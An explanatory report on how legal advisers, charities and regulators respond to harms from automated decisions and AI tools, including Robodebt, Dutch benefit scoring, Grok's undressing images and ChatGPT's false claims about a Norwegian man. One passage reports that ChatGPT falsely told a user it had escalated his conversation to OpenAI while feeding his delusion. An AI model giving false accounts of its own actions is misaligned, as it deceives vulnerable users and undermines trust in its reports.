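According to the notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025), the applicants and Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits, planned to ask for A$403.55 million of the compensation to be set aside for victims' claims. The remaining A$71.45 million, or 15%, would presumably go mostly to the funder. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If they receive the full A$403.55 million, each will get about A$3,200 on average, seven to eleven years after the debt letter. Robodebt wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, so many of those affected did not register.

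Royal commissions and class actions are too slow to help a claimant with a deadline next week, although a commission can compel ministers to testify and a class action can pay a hundred thousand people at once. In Australia, legal centres helped these claimants throughout, and their casework also supplied the evidence that income averaging was a general problem.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: warnings without effect

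The Dutch scandal is harder to blame on software, and casework had much less influence for a long time. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefit and demanded full repayment, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parent who had received €10,000 but underpaid her own share by €300 could owe the full €10,000. Officials and judges were applying a strict reading of the law, which did not require a computer.

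Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that from 2013 the tax office chose whom to check using a machine-learning risk model trained on earlier cases. Applications with high scores went to an official, who did not learn why the model had picked them. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Other families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency and stopped payments to all its customers.

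Eva González Pérez, a legal-aid lawyer in Helmond, has worked on these cases since 2014, according to Utrecht University's *Searching for the truth together*. She first suspected that the tax office was acting against a group because many of her clients used the same childminding agency. She took cases as far as the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. But the court backed the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so persuading a judge was much harder than in Australia, where the law favoured claimants from the start.

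People inside the government also warned it. Dutch News' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024) reports that Sandra Palmen, then a civil servant, urged the government in 2017 to compensate the victims, and it ignored her. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman described the treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh. Renske Leijten, an MP who campaigned for the parents, said ordinary tax officials knew about the damage and nobody acted on their warnings, according to Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020).

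Casework eventually succeeded through politics and the press. A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Utrecht University's *The career of ... Eva González Pérez* credits her with exposing the structural problems that led to the government's fall. But an independent committee found her complaints against two tax officials unfounded, according to a confidential draft report described by Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site. A scheme can ruin thousands of families without any official breaking a rule, so complaints about individuals are a weak tool.

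Paying the victims has also gone badly. The government first expected several thousand victims, offered each at least €30,000, and ended up compensating 44,000 people. At least 20,000 of them weren't victims, according to a newspaper's sources quoted by NL Times (2026), and officials' warnings about this again went unheeded. If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. Paying a flat sum after a light check is faster than having a lawyer prepare a file on each family, but deciding who qualifies still takes the same casework.

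Families who think they should get more compensation have to prove their losses, and they need their files to do so. Leiden University's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026) reports that the tax office still withholds documents explaining why it labelled parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, so their lawyers can't put all the facts before a court. The state pays for those lawyers, but according to Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, the scheme covers a number of hours fixed in advance, and only for the childcare benefit itself. It doesn't cover legal help with debts to the municipality that resulted from losing the benefit.

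Six children of Margreet ten Pas, one of the mothers, sued the Dutch state in May 2025 over the damage to their childhoods, according to NL Times' *Children in benefits scandal sue Dutch state for compensation* (2025).

### Finding the pattern sooner

In all three countries, advisers in different towns probably saw the same error long before anyone compared their files. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, built its Early Warning System to shorten that delay. Advisers across the country send in short accounts of cases that look wrong. CPAG's staff sort them by problem, use them to press the government for changes, and look for cases worth taking to court.

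Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, shows the kind of error such a collection can pick up. Software calculates the benefit every month from the earnings that arrive in that month's assessment period. Suppose a mother is paid on the last working day of each month, around when her assessment period ends. When the last day falls on a weekend, her employer pays early, and two salaries land in one period. The program then cuts her benefit as if her pay had doubled. In the next period it records no salary, but the higher benefit that month doesn't make up for the cut. A working parent may earn a certain amount each month before the benefit falls, and she can't use two months' allowance in one.

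Every step of that calculation followed the rule, so an official who checked one payment would have found nothing wrong. CPAG represented Danielle Johnson, a single mother who was losing about £500 a year, and a law firm represented the three other women who sued. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to fix the problem was irrational, and the government changed the regulations that November. The change helped everyone with the same pay dates, including people who had never spoken to an adviser.

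Like a helpline's caseload, a collection of this kind can't show how common a problem is. It also works only when victims know that something has happened to them, and some systems harm people before those people are aware of it, by choosing whom to investigate.

The French family benefits agency, the CNAF, gives each household a risk score to decide where to send inspectors. Its statistical model, fitted to the results of earlier checks, covers households totalling more than 32 million people. Families who are inspected do not see their score. Advisers would have had trouble noticing the scoring from case files, since an inspection may find nothing and leave no decision to appeal.

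La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the source code of older versions of the scoring model used by the CNAF, France's family benefits fund, and calculated scores for typical families. It found that having a low income, being unemployed, or claiming a disability allowance while working raised the score. In October 2024 it joined 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France, in asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system. The CNAF says the model looks for errors, which are more common where incomes change often. That may well be true, but people who are poor or disabled still face more inspections than others who are equally honest.

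### An arrest after a face-recognition match

Police can detain someone over a wrong face-recognition match before any adviser hears of the case. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Face-recognition software, which uses machine learning, had matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry still from a security video of someone stealing watches from a shop. Detectives then showed a set of photos including his to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video, and she picked him.

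Detectives arrested Williams on a lead from face-recognition software after treating a witness who hadn't been there as confirmation. Prosecutors dropped the case. A defence lawyer could achieve that alone, but changing the police's practice took the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan and a law-school clinic, which sued the city for him. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to review its earlier cases. It also agreed that police may not arrest anyone on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The ban on such line-ups probably matters most to other suspects, since without it detectives could have kept treating them as independent evidence, as they did with Williams.

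### What rights does a helper have to see the reasoning?

Whether the software learned from data made little difference to any of these people, but it can decide which laws they can use.

| System | Type of software | What the software produced |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Fixed formula | Hours of care |
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | Debts |
| Universal Credit pay dates | Fixed rule | Monthly payments |
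| Dutch childcare benefit | Machine learning, followed by officials applying a strict repayment rule | A choice of claims to check |
| French family benefits | Statistical model fitted to past checks | A choice of households to inspect |
| Detroit police | Machine learning | A possible suspect |

Article 15 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, usually for free. An adviser can use this right against a public agency, an employer or a bank. For certain automated decisions, Article 15 also gives a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

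Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national law. Benefits agencies typically rely on the last of these. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and demand that a human review it. A national law that allows automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

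The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the article doesn't apply if a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation after really considering the case. It does apply if the employee only rubber-stamps the result, but the applicant would have to find that out. The Dutch tax office could argue that Article 22 didn't apply because officials checked the flagged claims.

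The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. By the same logic, a score that almost entirely determines which families lose their benefits might count too, though a score that only triggers an inspection is further from a decision.

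A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, gave the customer a poor automated assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that a company that makes such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. It might be better to explain how different data would have changed the result. An explanation such as "two more years at the same address would have been enough" is much more useful to an adviser than a formula, because it shows which fact to check.

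Companies often refuse such requests by invoking trade secrets. The court held that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right. National law can't bar access to trade secrets as a general rule. Companies can therefore no longer refuse just by citing trade secrets, but the customer depends on an authority with its own backlog, and the adviser may never see the material.

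An explanation also doesn't reverse a decision. The GDPR hardly describes how contesting a decision should work, a gap that *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) discusses. Robodebt's rule would have been easy to explain, but it was unlawful. A clear account of how it divided annual income by 26 would have helped people only if somebody told them they could fight the decision.

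Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit to complain to the data protection authority or go to court for her, and to claim compensation where national law allows that. The organisation must already be active in data protection, so a welfare-rights charity may not qualify. Member states can also let organisations act without anyone's authorisation, which would suit the French scoring system, where people don't know they were harmed. Countries don't have to allow this, and Britain doesn't. A successful complaint leads to an order about data, and the claimant still has to go through the ordinary appeal to get her benefit back.

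The GDPR's protection may shrink. According to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and giving organisations more grounds to refuse or charge for access requests. Refusals would hurt advisers more than the Article 22 change, since nearly every case starts with an access request. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft from the member states dropped the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

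Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by covering decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a human signs off on them. The person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The high-risk list includes many systems used for hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must be good enough to let people challenge the decision effectively.

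This right mostly doesn't cover simple rules, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's comparison of travel records would almost certainly not count. Lawyers could argue about the Arkansas formula. The Dutch risk model would much more clearly count as an AI system.

It is also unclear when the right starts. The AI Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, did not list Article 86 among the provisions it postponed, but it did postpone the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. A claimant can argue that she has had the right since August 2026, and a company can reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. For systems already in use by 2 December 2027,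 the Act generally applies only after a significant change in design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A claimant whose benefits agency already uses a risk model may therefore have to wait until 2030, unless a court reads the rules more generously.

Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to file collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, according to the law-firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These actions are for consumers suing businesses, so they could help people whom a lender's system turned down, but parents in a dispute with a tax office would still need a different procedure.

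## What can they do when the AI tool itself causes the harm?

A takedown notice removes a published picture, but it doesn't stop the AI tool from making another, and hash matching usually won't recognise the new one. When the harm happens in a private conversation with a chatbot, there is no published content for a charity to report.

An intermediary organisation can still write to the company that built the tool, complain to a regulator, sue or help a victim sue, or count the harmful outputs and publish the result. Organisations tried all of these after people began using the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in images on X.

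### What the Grok counts measured

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has its own account on X. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could ask Grok to edit pictures on the platform. A man could now reply to a woman's holiday photo, tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and have it post the result publicly.

Because the images were public, outsiders could count them. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by subject. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. According to the first report from AI Forensics (2026), 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini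 model to judge age, and software can easily mistake a 19-year-old for a 17-year-old.

The best-known figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It estimates that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH scaled up the results from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok generated in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

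The figure for children is about 0.5% of 4.6 million, so it should rest on roughly 100 images in the sample. With so few, chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth either way, so the true number could be 19,000 or 28,000, both horrifying, even if the researchers judged every age correctly.

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
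| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images |
| Conger and colleagues | X data from the same episode | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Bloomberg, reporting Genevieve Oh's analysis | Images that Grok's account posted in 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised or undressed images an hour |

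The results differ partly because they use different definitions. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, counts only images of women. CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 images an hour. That is well above the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's rate, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), but Oh measured a single day.

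None of these figures is a count of victims. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its total can include invented people and adults who asked for pictures of themselves. The same woman may also appear in many images. But separate teams using different methods all produced estimates far higher than the 63 reports of shared deepfakes that the Revenge Porn Helpline received in 2025.

### What the company changed

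The defendants in a later Dutch lawsuit said that around 4 January they had strengthened the filters against sexualised images of children. Around 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and xAI said similar restrictions applied worldwide by 20 January.

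The share of images on X that AI Forensics was tracking had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to a later edition of its brief. The payment rule probably explains part of the drop, since it came first, but several changes came too close together to separate their effects. AI Forensics reported that Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, than Grok did on X. Outsiders can't count those images unless somebody publishes them.

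CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, after all of these changes, so it can't have caused them. The early press coverage and AI Forensics' first report, which used data up to 2 January, are more likely to have influenced them. CCDH's estimate was useful later, when a judge cited it.

Public counting also depends on the platform's cooperation. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, had been studying non-consensual sexual images on X more widely, but X blocked the research, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

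### Writing to the developer

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, says it warned xAI in August 2025, before any of this happened, that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", according to Deepfake Watch.

Reports to Offlimits, the Dutch expertise centre on online abuse, surged after Grok's editing feature appeared. On 4 February 2026 Offlimits sent xAI and X a formal letter demanding that they stop generating undressed images of real people without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. According to the judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026), the companies did not reply until 6 March, after Offlimits had filed suit. Their lawyers then "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images.

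When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its tests showed otherwise, and the lawyers asked for the account it had used, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. The request was reasonable, and a good report to an AI developer would have to contain similar details. An ordinary notice identifies a file, and anyone can check whether it has been removed by opening the link. A report about a generator describes a way of producing files, so the only way to check the repair is to try producing them again, preferably with several different prompts.

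The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok inside X refused them. The same prompt can give different results on different days or in different versions of the tool, so both sides may have been telling the truth about their own tests. The companies said they had not tried prompts that mentioned a child's age because such prompts are prohibited. Testing is harder for outside groups, since producing the evidence can be a crime. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let authorised organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, legally test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material.

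No AI developer appears to advertise a standing priority channel for outside organisations, as Meta does with its Trusted Partner program. Some may have private arrangements, as platforms do, and most offer everyone a report button or a support address. Offlimits got no reply for a month, despite its expertise and a lawyer's letter.

### Going to court without naming a victim

According to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026), Offlimits and the victim support fund Fonds Slachtofferhulp went to court because they thought regulators were moving too slowly. Dutch law lets a non-profit sue to protect other people's interests if it represents them adequately. Because Offlimits wanted a ban and no damages, the judge applied a lighter test and didn't require it to name any victims, so women didn't have to put their names on a lawsuit about fake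 nudes of them.

On 9 March, the day of the meeting, Offlimits had used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, with no check that he had consented. For the judge, reasonable doubt about the companies' assurances was enough. The companies had also weakened their case by arguing both that Grok couldn't produce child abuse material and that nobody could guarantee this completely.

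The claim needed two legal grounds. Undressing a real person in a picture breaches the GDPR because it processes that person's data unlawfully. A generated child may not be a real person with personal data, so for those images the judge relied on the general Dutch law of unlawful conduct. The companies argued that users make the pictures and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, so a court can order xAI to prevent the images whether or not it is liable for them.

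The ruling came on 26 March, 50 days after the letter. It bans xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and bars X from offering Grok while that continues. Each of the three companies sued risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argued in a statement the next day that the ban works worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. This is a sensible reading of the ban's practical effect, though the order protects only Dutch residents.

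It isn't publicly known whether the companies fully complied or paid anything. *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported research that found in June that users could still make deepfake nudes with Grok. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). Neither finding proves a breach of the Dutch order, because that would require evidence about a Dutch resident or about material in the Netherlands. The penalties stop growing after 100 days of violations, so a rich company could in principle pay the maximum and keep violating the order.

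Victims have sued as well. Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, that several people in the United States are suing over naked images that they say Grok made from photos of them as children. xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*). That suit fits the argument about users that failed in Amsterdam.

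### What regulators have done since January

Regulators have been slower. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction because the Online Safety Act covers standalone chatbots only in limited circumstances (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The same day, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced that it was investigating both companies (Figueiredo, 2026). Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not yet reached a finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

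The European Commission opened its own investigation under the DSA on 26 January, and Ireland's data protection authority followed in February. The Commission had not announced an outcome by early December. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports so far mentions Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). One report rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

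The comparison with Amsterdam is a little unfair to the regulators. The Dutch judge made an interim order on reasonable doubt, whereas a regulator must establish a breach and let the company respond, and can then impose a much larger fine. But both were too slow for a woman whose picture was on X in January.

She could have asked a trusted flagger. Grok's images on X were ordinary posts on an online platform, so a trusted flagger's notices about them had priority, which is why AI Forensics passed suspected images of minors to Point de Contact. The difficulty is the volume of images. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok made as many sexualised images in about ten minutes as e-Enfance sent notices as a trusted flagger in all of 2025. A flagger could get one woman's pictures removed sooner, but it couldn't use a notice against the editing feature.

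### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT about himself. It falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Chatbots produce text that is likely to follow the question, which is sometimes a detailed but false story. Holmen worried that others might see the answer and think "there is no smoke without fire".

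The Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. This suits the case better than defamation, because defamation normally requires that someone other than the victim received the false statement, and Holmen may have been the only person who saw it.

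It is harder to say what a correction would consist of. A benefits agency can change a wrong entry in a file, but a language model doesn't contain a sentence about Holmen that someone could edit. OpenAI could block answers about his name, which would also affect anyone who shares it, or train the model further, though the story might still come back in other words. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data at all, but accepted that people have rights over what a chatbot says about them. This view would still allow a complaint like Holmen's, which is about an output.

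Datatilsynet does not appear to have published a decision in the more than 20 months since. The complaint names OpenAI's American company, which matters because a case against its Irish subsidiary would normally go to the Irish regulator. An adviser with a similar client should expect an argument about which authority is responsible before anyone considers the false answer.

### Which AI services does the DSA cover?

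A trusted flagger couldn't have sent a priority notice about the answer ChatGPT gave Holmen. These notices go to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information users provide and spread it to the public at their request. ChatGPT gave its answer to one person. If somebody had posted a screenshot on Facebook, a flagger could have reported the post as defamatory, but deleting it wouldn't have stopped the chatbot from repeating the story.

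AI services come under the DSA's stricter rules when they are part of a service that already has to follow them, so the Commission can investigate Grok's functions on X. Google Search and Bing must also follow these rules, and in March 2024 the Commission asked both how they were handling the risks of generative AI.

ChatGPT's search function is the most obvious candidate for the extra duties that the Digital Services Act (DSA) places on very large search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users of it in the EU for the six months to September 2025, and a search engine can be designated "very large" at 45 million. OpenAI would then have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Designation wouldn't get a charity's reports handled faster, because Article 22, which gives trusted flaggers priority, covers online platforms but not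 search engines. But a group that had documented a hundred false answers could use them to show that the company's risk assessment was wrong.

### The Human Line Project

Over weeks of conversation, some people come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or that they have made a great discovery with its help. Others can't stop using one. Étienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after doctors hospitalised a relative who had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. He put a form on a website and asked people to describe what had happened to them or someone close to them. By early 2026 the project had gathered nearly 300 cases. It also runs online support groups.

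Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario who later joined the project, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. When he became suspicious, the chatbot told him that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole transcript, found that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support himself and at first got generic replies. He sued the company in November 2025, in one of seven cases filed together in California.

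Adler could establish this because Brooks had kept the conversation. A project that collects stories should also ask for the logs early, before a frightened relative deletes the account, because otherwise researchers have only a person's memory of a period when they were unwell. A few cases with logs are enough to show that a chatbot can behave in a certain way, and a developer can look for the same behaviour in other conversations.

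Even 300 good cases can't show how often this happens, or how often the chatbot is the cause. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so around 200,000 of them would fall ill in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many would presumably talk to it as they became ill. But the cases could also be a tiny part of a large problem, because people in a delusion don't think they need a support group. The same form also can't show which chatbot is the most dangerous, because the most popular one would produce the most reports anyway.

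OpenAI has much better data. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, which would be about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show whether chatbots caused these symptoms either, and outsiders can't check it. To find out whether chatbots make people ill, researchers would have to compare similar people who use them in different ways, or follow users from before their symptoms began. Either approach would require the company's cooperation or a large independent study.

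Trusted flagger status doesn't help here, since the conversations are private and mostly break no law. An organisation can help the family find a doctor and a lawyer and preserve the chat log. It can also write to the developer, though there is no guarantee that anyone will read the letter.

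## Who pays for this work, and what does the money do to it?

Writing a letter to an AI developer, a takedown notice or a benefits appeal takes hours of staff time, and the person who needs it usually pays nothing. Governments, foundations, donors, members, customers and sometimes the platforms pay instead. Any of these funders can affect which cases an organisation takes, what it will say in public and how long it can keep its staff.

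| Source of money | Cases it favours | Criticism it may discourage | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government project grant | Those that fit the programme's theme | Of the ministry | Until the project ends or priorities change |
| Platform | Problems on its own service | Of the platform | While the company finds it useful |
| Foundation | Those that fit its current interests | Of the foundation | Often a few years |
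| Donations | Those the public sympathises with | Of anyone donors like | Uncertain from month to month |
| Membership fees | The members' own | Of members | While members keep paying |
| Paid services | Those that teach something customers will buy | Of customers | The length of a contract |

A particular organisation may avoid all of these risks. The German campaign group Campact, a shareholder in HateAid, gets all its money from supporters and takes none from companies, parties or the state. That leaves it free to attack any company or minister, but people who pay for campaigns won't necessarily pay for a counsellor to answer the phone. Most organisations that take individual cases combine several sources of funding.

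### HateAid's accounts

HateAid's average staff fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, and its income changed sharply. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from HateAid's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2025*, and the 2023 figures from the previous accounts, HateAid (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked grants used, and related revenue | €3.04m | €4.17m | €2.56m |
| Free donations and other income | €0.73m | €1.31m | €4.42m |
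| Staff and other costs of its charitable work | €2.86m | €4.06m | €5.03m |

Earmarked money fell by €1.61 million in a year. The accounts don't list the funders or include a reason for the fall, so they don't show whether the German government was responsible.

Timing probably explains part of the fall. HateAid counts an earmarked grant as income only when it spends the money, and its unspent grants grew by €0.93 million during 2025. If it had spent that money too, the fall would have been about €0.68 million.

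The rest needn't be a government cut either. HateAid has to list its main sources of money by size in the German parliament's lobby register, and the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) puts gifts first and public grants second for 2024. Public money was therefore less than half of that year's €5.47 million, and private donors presumably earmarked a good part of the €4.17 million. A foundation's project may have ended in 2025, or a donor may have dropped its conditions, which would move the same money from the first row of the table to the second.

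The rise in free income is just as hard to explain. HateAid inherited an estate in 2024 and had to estimate its value because the inventory wasn't ready. Its balance sheet for that year includes residential property worth €722,251, which was no longer listed at the end of 2025. A correction to the estimate or a profitable sale could have added to the 2025 figure. Ordinary fundraising could have too, as HateAid's spending on it rose from €132,000 to €236,000. The American entry bans on its directors may also have prompted donations, but the bans came eight days before the end of the year.

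HateAid's spending also rose by nearly €1 million while its staff shrank. It may not have paid out all of that money yet, because the amount it had set aside for future costs grew by €1.5 million, mostly to cover risks from actions it takes for its charitable purposes. The accounts don't describe these actions, but they are probably lawsuits, since HateAid pays victims' legal costs.

Unrestricted money is worth more to HateAid than the same amount in earmarked grants because it can pay for work that no project covers, such as trusted flagging. Trusted flagger status took eight months to get and is unpaid, and HateAid has a lawyer check every item before reporting it. However, 85% of its notices in 2025 came from its work with victims, and HateAid (2025) said in a February statement that its grants from the family and justice ministries go only to victim support. The ministries have therefore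 probably helped to pay for finding the material it flags.

At the end of 2025, HateAid's own funds, excluding unspent grants, would have covered about seven months of its costs. That is comfortable for a charity of its size, because it can lose a grant without immediately having to lay off all its staff.

### Two British helplines

The Cyber Helpline has far less money to spare. Its income in the year to May 2025 was £403,457, according to its *Trustees Annual Report*. Grants brought in 40% of that, donations 38%, and sales, such as training and consulting, the other 22%. Three-quarters of its spending went on wages and pensions. Even after its best year so far, it had £70,384 left, a little over two months of costs.

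With this it opened 22,728 cases, at an average cost of about £16. A chatbot and online guides are enough for most users, and the helpdesk takes about a quarter of the cases. The helpdesk runs mainly on volunteers, 136 of whom gave 22,848 hours in the year. The charity values this time at over £2.5 million, or about £109 an hour. That is a fair rate for an experienced security consultant, but many of the volunteers are students or career changers. At £15 an hour, their time would be worth about £343,000, which is still nearly as much as the charity's budget.

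Volunteers cost the charity little, and no ministry can cut them. But those who join to gain cybersecurity experience often leave when they find a job in the field, so the charity has to keep training new ones. It uses some full-time staff for the riskier cases, such as stalking, where a client can't easily start again with someone new.

The training and consulting are partly meant to help online platforms treat victims better. A charity that sells advice to a platform knows more about how the platform works, but it could also lose the platform's business. The accounts don't list the customers.

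The British government has supported the Revenge Porn Helpline since it opened, and the Home Office now provides the grant. The helpline is part of the charity SWGfL and files no accounts of its own, so nobody can calculate its cost per case by the method used above. Because it has one main funder, a single decision in a spending round could close the helpline.

The grant doesn't seem to have kept the helpline quiet. On the day in February 2026 when making sexual deepfakes became an offence in England and Wales, it warned that "nudify" apps would remain a threat despite the new law (Revenge Porn Helpline, *Latest news and media about intimate image abuse*). SWGfL also publicised the government's rejection of most of the parliamentary committee's recommendations on intimate image abuse. These examples are encouraging, but outsiders can't see any criticism that staff decided not to publish.

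### What funders ask for in return

Grant conditions can shape casework even if the funder never interferes. The Austrian anti-racism association ZARA advises people on online hate. According to a ministerial answer published by Austria's parliament, it had to send its public funder monthly and quarterly reports, and a yearly report with results such as deletions, criminal complaints and convictions. It also had to submit receipts and its annual accounts.

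A government should check what its grants achieve, but if a grant officer counts deletions, an adviser will score better by reporting ten crude insults on Facebook than by spending the same week helping one woman whose picture is on a site that never replies. In 2025, Facebook removed nearly everything HateAid reported, while pornography sites removed very little.

ZARA covered 30% of its 2024 costs from donations, advertisements and events, so it isn't wholly dependent on the state. Its grants have still come under political attack. In May 2026 Austria's social affairs minister answered a parliamentary question about ZARA under the heading "NGO business". The question was a complaint about €397,350 for an association that couldn't guarantee that all its information was true, according to the minister's reply (Schumann, 2026). Such a question doesn't directly reduce ZARA's funding, but an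 official who has to draft the answer may hesitate over the next grant.

### The American entry bans

On 23 December 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced entry bans on five Europeans, including HateAid's managing directors, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg. The others were former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the heads of two non-profits, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index. According to a HateAid press release (2025), the State Department classed those affected as "radical activists" and "weaponized organizations", and cancelled Ballon's travel authorisation by email. The ban may also apply to their families.

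The US government argues that these people pressed American companies to censor speech. HateAid replied that it helps people use European law, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and that the US government was trying to intimidate its critics. It asked the German government and the European Commission to object clearly, saying that otherwise other organisations and researchers wouldn't dare to criticise American technology companies.

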